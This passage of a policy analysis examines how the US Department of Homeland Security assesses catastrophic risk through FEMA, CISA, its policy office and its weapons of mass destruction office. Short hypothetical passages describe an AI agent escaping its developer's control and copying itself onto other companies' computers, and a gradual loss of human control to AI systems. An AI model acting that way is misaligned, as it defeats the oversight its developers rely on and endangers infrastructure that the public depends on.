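| How DHS sets priorities | Size of the loss if the asset fails | Likelihood, vulnerability and consequences across functions | Overlap with foreign hackers' interests |
| Best suited to | Protecting known sites | Tracing failures between sectors | Preparing particular companies for cyberattack |
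| Main weakness | Dependencies are hard to see | Few outsiders understood it | Natural and accidental hazards can drop out |

Some of the help these companies receive would be useful whatever caused a disruption. In its assessments, CISA asks how a company could isolate its systems from a compromised network, keep a minimum service going and recover. A water utility that can run its pumps by hand is better prepared for a cyberattack, a solar storm or a faulty software update. The 2026 approach could therefore reduce catastrophic risk at some important companies, but it gives CISA less reason to compare hazards.

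The talks also depend on companies' willingness to reveal their weaknesses. DHS ended the legal framework for confidential discussions in 2025 and proposed a replacement in July 2026 (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*).

### How far the center could go

The NRMC covers a wider range of risks than most of DHS, but a narrower range than the 2022 Act. Its 2021 risk register covered cyberattacks, supply chains, false information, natural hazards and climate change, pandemics, and terrorism. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could fit under natural hazards. Nuclear war has no obvious place in the register, although the work on electromagnetic pulses covers one of its effects.

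The larger limitation is that the center measures harm mainly by the failure of infrastructure. In a pandemic, it analyzes sick workers, overloaded hospitals and broken supply chains. These are important, but a disease could kill millions of people who don't work in critical jobs while infrastructure kept running. Similarly, people could gradually lose control of their government to AI systems that kept every service running. An analyst might fit that danger under the critical functions of operating government or preserving constitutional rights, but the engineering methods used for a power grid would do little to help assess it.

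How far ahead the center looks depends on the question. RAND's climate work extended to 2100, further than anything in FEMA's planning system, while CISA's current strategy runs to 2030 and its latest goals cover one fiscal year. DHS has no better method than the center's for tracing how one failure leads to another, and this method could have informed the discussion of economic disruption in RAND's 2024 assessment. The center has no comparable advantage in estimating the likelihood of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

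Its main weakness is limited authority. CISA has called its staff the nation's ["risk advisors"], but most of the infrastructure belongs to private companies that can decline the advice and often have a financial reason to. If a $50 million backup system would save its owner $10 million in expected losses and everyone else $200 million, the country would gain from it but the owner would lose money. Only a subsidy, a regulation or a contract is likely to change the owner's decision, and CISA usually has none of these to offer.

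The Secretary of Energy, by contrast, can order grid operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid security emergency. Congress has also given CISA some power over companies. A 2022 law directs it to require reports of major cyberattacks, but in February 2026 DHS was still arranging meetings to hear comments on the proposed rule. Other governments sometimes turn CISA's advice into law. In March 2020, CISA published guidelines on which workers were essential during the pandemic, and several states wrote them into their rules on workplace closures.

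The center is also limited by staff and money, since breaking down thousands of subfunctions and keeping the results current take years of steady work. The framework may also not last. Congress wrote the modeling program into law, but the center began with a Secretary's announcement, and CISA created the list of functions itself. Andersen or a later director could change the agency's priorities without asking Congress.

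## The policy office and department-wide risk assessment

The DHS policy office, formally the Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans, is the natural place to compare risks such as pandemics, cyberattacks, and floods across the department. Neither FEMA nor CISA has that job. DHS has tried several times since 2007 to assess risk across its missions, and those attempts are the closest precedent for the assessment Congress ordered in 2022.

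### What the under secretary can require

Secretary Michael Chertoff set up a central policy office in 2005. The Heritage Foundation's *Why a Policy Undersecretary Office for Homeland Security Department Remains Essential* counts a strategy for reforming the Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of partner countries make short visits without a visa, among the office's main achievements. Congress then let the program expand, and eight more countries joined, including South Korea and the Czech Republic.

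Chertoff wanted an under secretary to run the office, but only Congress could create the post, which it did not do until December 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of Strategy, Policy, and Plans*, the under secretary needs Senate confirmation and is the Secretary's principal policy adviser. The duties include department-wide strategic planning, long-term goals informed by risk analysis, the councils where DHS leaders meet, and the department's international work. The office also keeps immigration statistics.

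The Secretary may appoint one deputy under secretary in the policy office, who must be a career employee, and needs permission from Congress to add another. The December 2022 defense act that contained the 2022 Act also gave the office an assistant secretary for economic security and trade. The catastrophic-risk sections give the office no role of its own.

The heads of FEMA, CISA and the other DHS agencies must coordinate with the policy office when they set or change policies or strategic planning guidance, and they must supply statistics on their operations. Suppose the under secretary concluded that FEMA should rehearse for an engineered pandemic, and that CISA should help a vital chemical supplier that no foreign hacker has targeted. The under secretary could raise both ideas at a leadership council and press for them in planning guidance. But the statute doesn't empower the under secretary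 to choose FEMA's exercises, reassign CISA's staff or withhold either agency's money. Those orders would have to come from the Secretary. The FEMA Administrator is by law an adviser to the President on emergency management, and could appeal to the President directly.

In 2019, DHS's *Office of the Secretary* described the policy office as a "central resource" for planning and for helping leaders make decisions. That describes its powers fairly. Its influence depends on how much the Secretary wants its advice, and on which subjects.

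### The Office of Risk Management and Analysis

The first attempt at department-wide risk analysis began outside the policy office. In 2007, DHS took a risk group out of its infrastructure protection office and made it a separate Office of Risk Management and Analysis. The office was part of the new National Protection and Programs Directorate, which later became CISA. DHS officials testified that year that several parts of the department had been working independently, and that the directorate would link their programs on the basis of risk.

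According to DHS's 2008 description, *Office of Risk Management and Analysis*, the office was to set common standards and check whether programs were measurably reducing risk. The directorate's under secretary chaired a Risk Steering Committee whose members included the heads of the department's agencies. This work produced a dictionary, whose first edition defined more than 70 terms in 2008. DHS (2010) added another 50. Shared definitions matter because two agencies cannot compare their estimates if they mean different things by "vulnerability".

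Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which runs expert studies for the National Academies, to examine how DHS analyzed risk. Its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged that the new office had made a reasonable start but found few signs of influence. People elsewhere in DHS rarely mentioned the office when they discussed risk analysis with the reviewers. Most of the office's staff had no experience in risk analysis when they joined, and security clearances added 6 to 12 months to hiring. Steering committee members mostly sent junior delegates to meetings, and the agendas of two recent meetings consisted of updates and information sharing. The reviewers acknowledged that an office of this kind is supposed to work with a light touch, but they suspected that it was adding little.

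In *Statement for the Record*, Rand Beers (2012), who ran the directorate that housed the office, told a House committee that Congress had directed DHS in the 2012 appropriations bill to eliminate the office and move its core function to the policy office. He gave no reason for the decision. The move made some sense because the policy office works more closely with the Secretary, but it closed the only DHS office devoted to risk across the department after about five years.

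### The risk formula and an adversary who adapts

DHS analysts treated risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, or R = f(T, V, C). For an attack, threat is the chance that somebody attempts it, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the resulting harm. DHS often multiplied the three: R = T × V × C.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 10 percent chance of being attacked in a given year, an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, and a successful attack would do $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.5 × $2 billion, or $100 million a year. If better guards and fences cut the chance of success to 10 percent, the formula gives $20 million, so the new security appears to save $80 million a year.

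This calculation assumes that the attackers do not react. The National Research Council explained that multiplying the three factors works when they are independent, as they often are for natural hazards. But terrorists look for weak targets. They might turn to a second plant without new guards, where an attack would have a 50 percent chance of success and a successful one would do $1.6 billion in damage. The expected loss would then be 0.10 × 0.5 × $1.6 billion, or $80 million a year. The guards at the first plant would have saved the country $20 million a year, a quarter of the savings calculated from the formula.

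The reviewers wanted DHS to stop using the multiplied version as its general definition. They recommended methods that let the threat change, such as game theory and "red teams" of experts who try to get past a defense. Natural hazards can also violate the assumption of independence, though more slowly. The National Research Council noted that a better levee encourages people to build behind it, which raises the damage from a flood that gets through.

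The same problem arises with some global catastrophic risks. A group planning a biological attack could choose a pathogen that existing vaccines do not cover, whereas a larger food reserve does not change the chance of a volcanic eruption. For deliberate threats, a coordinating office would need intelligence as well as statistics to estimate how each defense might change an enemy's plans.

### Unlike harms on one scale

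Suppose a flood and a terrorist attack are equally likely. The flood would kill 10 people and cost $5 billion, while the attack would kill 500 people and cost $1 billion. An official who counts each death as $5 million of harm would rank the flood higher, with total harm of $5.05 billion against $3.5 billion for the attack. At $10 million per death, the attack would rank higher, with $6 billion against $5.1 billion.

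More data would not settle which official is right. The reviewers called the relative importance of different harms a political question, and cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always satisfy a few basic conditions. They therefore recommended that DHS use a comparative assessment, in which analysts set the risks side by side and leave deaths, dollars and social disruption in their own units. They advised against an integrated assessment, which reduces all risks to one measure.

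This is good advice for a department that deals with hurricanes, smuggling and terrorism, but it matters less for global catastrophic risk. Mass death is a central harm of nuclear war, severe pandemics and supereruptions, so analysts can at least compare them by number of deaths. Estimating their likelihood is harder, as RAND's researchers found in 2024.

The reviewers were more hopeful about comparing remedies. Public health laboratories and trained epidemiologists help against both biological attacks and natural outbreaks, so analysts can compare investments by how much protection each provides across several dangers. An office with a limited budget could begin with such comparisons without first agreeing on whether pandemics are worse than earthquakes.

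### What the reviewers found fit for use

The National Research Council examined six DHS models and methods and found that only those for natural hazards were good enough to support decisions. The department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the state of the art because analysts had long records and could test predictions against real disasters. The council advised placing "only low confidence" in most of the department's other risk analyses until the department fixed their faults.

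The National Research Council accepted the idea of breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but complained that DHS documented its models poorly, seldom submitted them to outside experts and reported results far more precisely than the evidence allowed. In one demonstration for downtown Chicago, using made-up data, analysts calculated a security index of 52.48 before a set of improvements and 68.78 afterwards, and described the change as a 31.06 percent fall in vulnerability. The council pointed out that if each figure could be off by 20 percent, the true index might have been higher before the improvements than after.

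DHS also had trouble persuading another department to use its work. It produced regular bioterrorism assessments for agencies that had to prepare for an attack, but Health and Human Services, which had to choose what vaccines and drugs to buy for such emergencies, declined to rely on the 2006 and 2008 editions. Health officials had received a document without the software or underlying data, so they could not test how different assumptions changed the results. They also thought DHS was asking the wrong questions in a planned assessment of chemical terrorism, and DHS would not change them. A DHS representative replied that the Defense Department, the Food and Drug Administration and the White House were satisfied with the bioterrorism assessment, but Health and Human Services was one of its main customers.

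This episode is a warning for any plan to coordinate catastrophic-risk work from DHS. If the Secretary cannot enforce an assessment, it has to be useful to the people who spend the money. Sharing the model would have reduced DHS's control over the result, but might have led someone to use it.

The head of the risk office, Tina Gabbrielli, had proposed a much larger role, suggesting that the Secretary of Homeland Security could serve as the country's chief risk officer and coordinate homeland security risk work nationally. The reviewers rejected the idea, arguing that one office could not master subjects ranging from engineering to disease and law without becoming a large agency itself. They also thought DHS should first show that it could coordinate risk management within the department, where shifting staff and priorities had been a problem.

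The first argument applies most strongly to an office that tries to do all the analysis itself. A coordinating body could leave most of that work to the specialist agencies, though it would still need enough experts to question their numbers. The second argument is harder to answer, and the closure of the risk office two years later did not weaken it.

### The Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011

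DHS's next large assessment followed much of the National Research Council's advice, though the review may not have been the reason. In 2011, President Obama ordered a new national preparedness goal, and the Secretary led an assessment of the threats the country should prepare for, with help from intelligence agencies and other departments. *Strategic National Risk Assessment Unclassified Documentation of Findings* calls it the first national risk assessment in the United States.

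*The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (DHS, 2011) lists 23 kinds of events. To qualify, an event had to have a clear beginning and end, a direct link to homeland security, and the potential to test the whole nation's preparedness. DHS also set minimum levels of harm for many of the events.

| Group | Events | Examples of thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (9) | Earthquake, flood, hurricane, wildfire, tsunami, volcanic eruption, solar storm, pandemic influenza, foot-and-mouth disease | $100 million in direct losses for an earthquake, flood, hurricane or wildfire |
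| Technological or accidental (4) | Chemical release, dam failure, reactor accident, contaminated food | One death for a dam failure; 100 people in hospital and a response in several states for contaminated food |
| Deliberate (10) | Nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and explosive attacks; armed assault; aircraft used as a weapon; poisoned food; cyberattacks on data and on physical infrastructure | $1 billion in losses for a cyberattack on data; no minimum for a nuclear attack |

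Analysts estimated how often each event would happen, using historical records, government models and expert judgment. They then estimated six kinds of harm: deaths, injuries and illnesses, direct economic costs, displacement of people, psychological distress and environmental damage. They gave low, high and best estimates, and kept the six harms separate. When they had too little evidence to give numbers, as with the frequency of extreme solar storms, they described the risk in words.

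The results allowed comparisons only to within about a factor of ten, so an analyst could distinguish an event expected to kill thousands of people from one expected to kill dozens, but could not rank two events with similar expected tolls. Reporting results this coarsely was an improvement on the Chicago demonstration, which gave figures to decimal places. The team also compared terrorism with natural disasters numerically, which the National Research Council had considered very difficult. Outsiders cannot judge how well it did this because most of the results are classified.

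The public summary warned that pandemic influenza could kill hundreds of thousands of Americans. COVID-19 later killed more than a million. Influenza was the only pandemic disease the assessment had analyzed, though DHS advised planners to consider other diseases that might cause a pandemic.

The assessment's omissions matter more than its method for global catastrophic risk. Its nuclear scenario was a terrorist bomb in one American city, so it did not cover war between nuclear powers. Its volcanic scenario was an eruption in the Pacific Northwest that affected the surrounding region and areas to the east. It did not include asteroid impacts or out-of-control technology. Because it covered only events with clear beginnings and endings, it also excluded slow changes in the economy, society and the environment, which DHS hoped to include in later editions. DHS acknowledged that the historical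 data it used might not adequately capture rare events with very large consequences.

The assessment looked only five years ahead, according to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft that includes the 2011 material. FEMA's *Strategic National Risk Assessment (SNRA)*, a training course page, says the analysis makes long-term risk trends more visible. That description is generous, because the assessment covered such a short period and set most trends aside.

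The *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) updated the earlier assessment and again concentrated on contingent risks, meaning events that may or may not happen. FEMA's 2019 national hazard assessment left out the frequency estimates needed to compare risks.

### The quadrennial reviews and RAND's method

In 2007, Congress created another way to get a department-wide view when it required the Secretary to conduct a Quadrennial Homeland Security Review in consultation with other departments. A 2016 amendment added the under secretary for policy to the officials who must take part. The law also provides for a separate assessment of electromagnetic pulses and solar storms every four years, so one of the dangers that worried the sponsors of the 2022 Act was already due for study much more often than the Act requires.

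The 2010 review organized the department's work into five missions: preventing terrorism, securing borders, enforcing immigration law, protecting cyberspace and making the country resilient to disasters. GAO found that DHS had named threats in the review but had not carried out a national risk assessment for it. The 2014 review used risk analysis more, but GAO found that DHS had not documented how it combined its studies, which made the conclusions hard to reproduce.

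The next review was due in about 2018, but DHS did not publish one until April 2023, four months after the 2022 Act became law. The 2023 review added a sixth mission, combating crimes of exploitation such as human trafficking. The reviews are useful for understanding how the department sees its purpose, but less useful for deciding whether to spend money on pandemics or cyberattacks, because they list missions without ranking the dangers within them.

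GAO's criticisms shaped the next attempt. According to RAND (2018), the policy office's Strategy, Plans, Analysis, and Risk unit asked RAND in 2016 to identify the greatest natural and human-made risks and help DHS set priorities among its missions. RAND designed a method that DHS could repeat, with a consistent way of describing each threat. The method is public, but the threat summaries are in a companion volume that RAND did not release.

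This work fixed some of the faults that the National Research Council had found, especially poor documentation. It did less to reduce the department's reliance on contractors, which the council had also criticized. The reviewers had warned that DHS staff who only manage outside experts eventually lose the knowledge they need to judge the work. DHS still used RAND again for the 2024 assessment.

### Effects on plans and budgets

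The 2011 assessment is the one most likely to have changed a plan. DHS says officials used it to develop the National Preparedness Goal and compared the Goal's list of capabilities with the 23 events to look for gaps. The assessment had a lasting use, because FEMA's system of targets and exercises still builds on the Goal.

The assessment's influence on priorities is less obvious. Its main published conclusion was that many different threats pose a significant risk, which supported the all-hazards approach FEMA already favored. Almost any plausible results would have supported that conclusion. On spending, the 2011 document said only that the assessment could inform discussions about investment.

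Risk formulas did affect some of FEMA's grants. In 2008 the agency awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants, and programs covering over half of its grant money used some form of risk analysis. But FEMA lacked the staff to study every applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability at 1 for all of them. It usually weighted threat at 20 percent and consequences at 80 percent, and it measured consequences mostly by population. Congress also guaranteed each state a minimum amount from the main state program. The National Research Council considered the grants reasonably well run given these political limits, but advised FEMA to admit that it was largely distributing money by population.

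A better example comes from the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs bridges, tunnels and airports. With help from DHS, analysts simulated a bomb blast at one of the authority's sites and found that the damage could be worse than its engineers had expected. They then estimated how far different combinations of reinforcement and security would reduce the risk, and the authority chose one it could afford. The analysis led to action because one organization owned the structure, controlled the budget and had a definite choice to make, none of which is normally true of a global catastrophic risk.

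The policy office hoped for a similar effect across DHS. The first goal listed in RAND's *Overview of the Homeland Security National Risk Characterization* is to inform the Future Years Homeland Security Program, the department's multi-year spending plan. That was the right goal, since a risk ranking changes little if it doesn't affect the budget. But in 2020, two years after RAND published its method, Warrick and Durkovich reported a distance between policy and budget officials, which suggests that DHS was not yet routinely using the ranking to inform its budget.

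### The policy office as a coordination home

The policy office has the broadest view of any DHS office because the under secretary's work covers every DHS agency and the department's foreign relations. It could therefore compare the risk of an earthquake with that of an engineered virus, and it has no disaster fund or infrastructure program of its own to defend. But its assessments have concentrated on events inside the United States, so it would need to add nuclear war and other dangers that begin abroad. It would also need to look much further ahead than the 2011 assessment, which covered five years.

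The office can buy good research, and its staff can learn from RAND's methods, but it would need to hire permanent specialists who can challenge contractors and other departments. It would also need help from intelligence agencies, which took part in 2011 but have no guaranteed role under the 2022 Act.

The policy office's greatest weakness is its lack of authority. FEMA can assign work to other departments after a disaster declaration, and CISA can offer companies technical help. The policy office can do neither, and it has no grant program of its own to encourage cooperation. It could shape the whole department's plans if the Secretary firmly supported it, but otherwise agencies could ignore its rankings. Even with that support, it would have to persuade other departments, such as Energy or Health and Human Services.

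The policy office survived several changes of administration and gained a firmer legal basis in 2016, but the risk work attached to it repeatedly stopped and started. The risk office began under Chertoff and lasted only about three years after he left, and the department missed a cycle of the quadrennial review despite a legal deadline. The law now protects the under secretary's post, but it does not require the policy office to keep a permanent team of risk analysts. If a Secretary built one for catastrophic risk, a successor could reassign its staff, or Congress could remove it in an appropriations bill, as it did with the risk office.

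## Technological, global and slow-building threats

The weaknesses of FEMA, the NRMC and the policy office matter more for some dangers than for others. Four cases can be used to assess the whole department: an engineered pandemic, a severe accident or attack involving advanced AI, a nuclear war abroad that cuts the world's food supply, and climate change that builds over decades. The questions for each are who would notice the danger first, who could prevent it, what would bring DHS in, and what the department could then do.

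### An engineered pandemic

Suppose someone releases an engineered respiratory virus in a busy airport, and the people it infects spread it for several days before they feel ill. A hospital laboratory would probably notice first, when its tests could not explain why patients were so sick. It would alert state health officials and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Delay at this stage would let the outbreak grow quickly. If infections double every five days, 100 become 6,400 within a month.

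DHS has had its own warning system, BioWatch, since 2003. GAO director Tina Won Sherman told a House subcommittee in *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) that about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, draw in air, which laboratories test for biological agents. In 2021 the DHS inspector general found that BioWatch had equipment in only 22 states and monitored 6 of the 14 agents known to be threats, according to Axios' *DHS IG finds holes in U.S. bioterrorism detection system* (2021). A newly designed virus would not be among the 14. DHS also runs the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, which combines health data from other agencies, so it would usually learn of an outbreak after they did.

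Biosurveillance is now one of the top three priorities of the department's Science and Technology Directorate, according to *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026). The directorate plans to hire biosurveillance staff and may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It already tests about 16 detection technologies at a time in the New York subway. Its chief scientist, Samuel Howerton, worries about careless researchers as well as attackers. Better sensors could help detect a release sooner but would do little to prevent one.

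Departments other than Homeland Security have most of the power to address biological threats. Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture regulate the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, and Health and Human Services also funds much of the research. Commerce licenses exports of some biological equipment, and State leads diplomacy on the treaty banning biological weapons. Work on vaccines and drugs is also done outside Homeland Security. In September 2026, the National Institutes of Health and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (DOW), agreed to work together on medical defenses against weapons of mass destruction and new diseases (Edwards, 2026, *DOW, NIH Sign Agreement on Medical Countermeasures*).

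DHS would take on a large role once Health and Human Services asked for help or the President declared an emergency, as happened with COVID-19. It could then move supplies, screen travelers and advise states on which workers to keep at their jobs. A much deadlier virus would make all of this harder, because truck drivers and FEMA staff would fall ill or stay home.

### A severe AI accident or attack

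An AI agent that escaped its developer's control, or that a hostile group used deliberately, could copy itself onto other companies' computers and disrupt payment systems and power utilities. The developer, a cloud computing company or a victim would probably notice first, and DHS would depend on them to report it. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious safety incidents, but to the state's emergency services office rather than to DHS. DHS has been writing a federal rule on reporting cyberattacks, but it concerns companies that run critical infrastructure, so a victim would be more likely than the developer to report under it.

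Preventing the accident would depend mainly on how the developer trained, tested and secured the system. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of advanced chips, which may slow a foreign developer but not an American one. DHS has no general power to make a company delay, test or withdraw a model.

The department would get involved if the agent disrupted infrastructure. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect or repair vulnerable computers, a stronger power than it has over most private companies. It could also warn utilities about the agent's methods and help them isolate their networks. If the power failed, the President could declare an emergency and FEMA could send generators. But none of these steps would shut down copies of the agent running on servers abroad.

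A slower loss of control would be even harder for DHS to handle. If companies and officials gradually came to rely on AI systems with aims nobody intended, there might never be a particular day when the department had reason to step in.

### A distant nuclear war and American food

A nuclear war between two countries in Asia might not damage any American buildings. American military satellites would detect the explosions within minutes. Scientists at NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration would then track the smoke, and the Department of Agriculture would estimate how far harvests could fall as soot blocked sunlight. The President, the State and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies would have had some chance to prevent the war through diplomacy, deterrence or early warning, but DHS would have had almost none.

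The United States would be better placed than most countries. Feeding 340 million people 2,100 calories a day for a year would take about 77 million metric tons of grain, at roughly 3,400 calories per kilogram. American farmers normally harvest more than 350 million tons of corn alone, mostly for animal feed, fuel and export. Even half that harvest would provide more than twice the calories people needed, though they would also need other foods for a healthy diet. The government would have to decide how much grain to take from livestock and ethanol plants, and how much to keep exporting to countries where people were starving.

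Those decisions would fall mainly to the President and the Department of Agriculture. The Stafford Act defines an emergency broadly enough for the President to bring in FEMA if states ran short of food, and FEMA could help deliver it. But FEMA's usual system sends goods from places that have them to places that don't. The relief annex that Congress ordered in 2022 also fits poorly because it assumes failed infrastructure and crippled local government. After a distant war, roads and state agencies might work normally while shops ran out of food.

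Most of the deaths would be overseas, and DHS exists to protect Americans at home. It could keep the American food supply running and still have little effect on the size of the global catastrophe.

### Climate change over decades

Government scientists have already detected climate change, so early detection is not the problem. Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy have the main power to limit climate change, along with the State Department in negotiations with other countries. DHS mostly deals with the damage.

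The federal government declares disasters one event at a time. A flood or wildfire can lead to a declaration, but a gradual rise in temperature or sea level usually does not. Governors asked for declarations over extreme heat in 1980, 1995 and 2022, and the federal government refused each time. In the 2022 case, which also involved wildfires in California, FEMA explained that it judged separate events, not seasonal or general atmospheric conditions. Governors also have to document the damage, which is easier for a collapsed bridge than for a heat death that a doctor may record as heart failure.

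The Stafford Act may already allow the President and FEMA to act on more slow-building disasters if they choose to. Its list of natural catastrophes includes drought, which develops slowly, and Deanne Criswell, then FEMA's administrator, testified in 2023 that the agency did not need a change in the law to cover extreme heat.

FEMA grants can also pay for flood barriers, backup power and cooling centers before a disaster, but the priorities for this work have changed with each recent president. FEMA's strategic plan covered climate change under President Obama, left it out under President Trump and made it a main goal under President Biden. In February 2025, Secretary Kristi Noem told DHS staff to end all climate change activities as far as the law allowed. Such changes make planning difficult for a town that needs 20 years to move homes away from a rising sea.

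### Why DHS comes in late

| Case | Who notices first | Who can prevent it | What brings DHS in | What DHS could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Hospitals and health agencies; BioWatch for some known agents | Health and Human Services, Agriculture, Commerce, State and the FBI | A request from Health and Human Services or an emergency declaration | Move supplies, screen travelers, advise on essential workers |
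| AI accident or attack | The developer, a cloud company or a victim | The developer; Commerce through chip exports; Congress through new law | Disruption of infrastructure or federal computers | Warn companies, order civilian agencies to protect their systems, send relief |
| Nuclear war abroad | The military and intelligence agencies; then climate and farm scientists | The President, State, Defense and Energy | Food shortages or other harm inside the United States | Help distribute food and keep supply chains working |
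| Climate change | Scientists, who have already noticed | Congress, the Environmental Protection Agency, Energy and State | Separate floods, fires and storms | Pay for recovery and some local protection |

In every case, DHS gains most of its powers after something has gone wrong. That makes sense for a hurricane, because nobody can prevent one and states should normally manage their own emergencies, but it works badly for a virus when infections double every five days.

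The department's authority also mostly stops at the border, while any of these four dangers could begin abroad. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, announced in August that it and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had removed radioactive cobalt-60 from a facility in Guatemala. A terrorist could use such material in a bomb that spreads radiation. DHS usefully screens cargo for radiation at American ports, but removing the material abroad deals with the danger earlier.

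DHS also tends to measure harm by damage to infrastructure, so it is less useful for addressing a famine overseas or a gradual loss of human control over AI.

The health, energy, defense, state and commerce departments hold most of the powers that could stop these dangers at their source. Congress could give DHS more of these powers, as it once did for chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, DHS could inspect plants and require them to report dangerous materials. But Congress let that authority expire in July 2023 and still had not renewed it eight months later, when Sherman testified.

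### The weapons of mass destruction office

DHS's most serious effort on technological threats was its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The department formed it in December 2017 from its nuclear detection office, most of its health office and parts of other offices, including the policy office. A 2018 law made it responsible for DHS strategy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for coordinating with other federal efforts. DHS (2024) testified to Congress that the office was a peer of FEMA and CISA in managing incidents involving weapons of mass destruction.

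The office's best work as a coordinator concerned chemical attacks. GAO found in 2018 that several DHS agencies were buying chemical detectors and helping cities prepare without any department-wide direction. The office issued a strategy in December 2019 and an implementation plan involving 16 parts of DHS in September 2021. Agreeing on that plan took three years within a single department, so one that also involved Energy, Defense, and Health and Human Services would probably take longer.

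Another program, Securing the Cities, gave state and local officials equipment and training to find nuclear and radioactive material. By 2024 it covered 13 regions. GAO found in 2019 that the office could not fully track how the regions spent the money, and the office fixed this by October 2021. But in March 2024 GAO found that the office had still not clearly told the regions what performance it expected.

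The biological programs had more trouble. DHS had put BioWatch into service without enough testing, according to a National Academies study that Sherman cites. In 2019 the department began work on a replacement that risked producing more false alarms. By March 2024, DHS had still not shown that it was checking whether the new technology was ready before making major purchasing decisions. The office had made progress, carrying out nine of the 13 recommendations GAO had made since 2018, but GAO added five more that month.

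Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office from 2023 to 2025, defended it in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She reports that Seattle's BioWatch committee was the only place where the city's public health and public safety leaders met regularly, and that this group was the first to detect COVID-19 in the United States. She credits the relationships among its members, since BioWatch was not designed to find that virus. Callahan is not a neutral judge of her own office, and doctors might have found the first patient without the committee. Still, her account suggests that regular meetings can be useful even when the sensors don't detect the threat.

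The office's future was seldom secure. HSToday's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes* reports that leaders of both parties questioned cuts to its programs during President Trump's first term. In 2022 DHS moved its chief medical officer out of the office to lead a separate Office of Health Security. Gilmer's *DHS Revamps Health Office as Lawmakers Plan Broader Overhaul* reports that Peters and Portman, the sponsors of the 2022 Act, were then writing a bill to reform and renew the weapons office, whose authorization was due to expire in 2023. The House voted unanimously to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul held up the renewal, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. According to the same article, the office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors.

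In February 2026, Representative Andy Ogles introduced a bill to extend the authorization to February 2027, according to Congress.wiki's *Preserving Counterterrorism Capabilities Act of 2026* (2026). But the House passed the 2026 appropriations act on April 30, and that act broke up the office. The table of transfers in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* adds up to about $375 million:

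| Where the work went | Approximate amount | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA | $217 million | Training, Securing the Cities, biological support and general operations |
| Secretary's headquarters | $57 million | Risk assessment, detection planning and the biosurveillance center |
| Science and Technology Directorate | $54 million | Research, forensics and new detectors |
| Customs and Border Protection, the Coast Guard and other agencies | $47 million | Radiation scanners and portable detectors |

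Congress put the risk assessment work in the policy office and told the Secretary to appoint a senior career official as coordinator for the whole department. In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a commentary on a specialist blog, Coyle (2026) approves of some of the moves, such as giving radiation scanners to the border agency that uses them. But he expects a coordinator to have much less influence than the assistant secretary who used to lead the CWMD office. He also points out that Congress needs to rewrite the law that created that office.

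The breakup may have one benefit for catastrophic risk, because the policy office gained about $33 million for risk assessment and detection planning and could build on that work to compare a wider range of dangers. But the office may not keep the money for long. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration's 2027 budget request would put the risk, policy, intelligence and biosurveillance work in a new office within CISA. That would reunite the work, but in an agency that focuses mainly on infrastructure.

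### DHS's work on AI

The weapons office also produced the department's main study of catastrophic misuse of AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the study, which DHS delivered to him in April 2024 and published that June. It warned that AI could improve attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). Callahan said in GZERO's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that AI would lower barriers for everyone, including people who meant harm, and that the study looked for ways to limit this without stifling useful research.

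The study linked the danger partly to limits in American regulation of biological and chemical security, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. This finding was useful because the government could change those rules, though DHS could not rewrite most of them itself. DHS's recommendations built on voluntary promises that AI companies had made to the White House, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. The study is now more than two years old, and the office that wrote it no longer exists.

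DHS also set up an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise the Secretary on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. Its members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with researchers, public officials and civil rights leaders. That November, DHS published a voluntary framework, written with the board, on what AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. The board ended in January 2025, when the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees.

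The board gave the Secretary direct contact with the people who would probably notice an AI accident first. That could have been valuable in an emergency, but the board had no power over the companies, and some of its members ran firms whose products it discussed. The department's recent AI work in this area focuses more on using the technology. Wilkinson reports that in 2026 the department asked companies how AI could improve biosurveillance and offered prizes for software that helps identify biological threats.

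### One set of measures for many dangers

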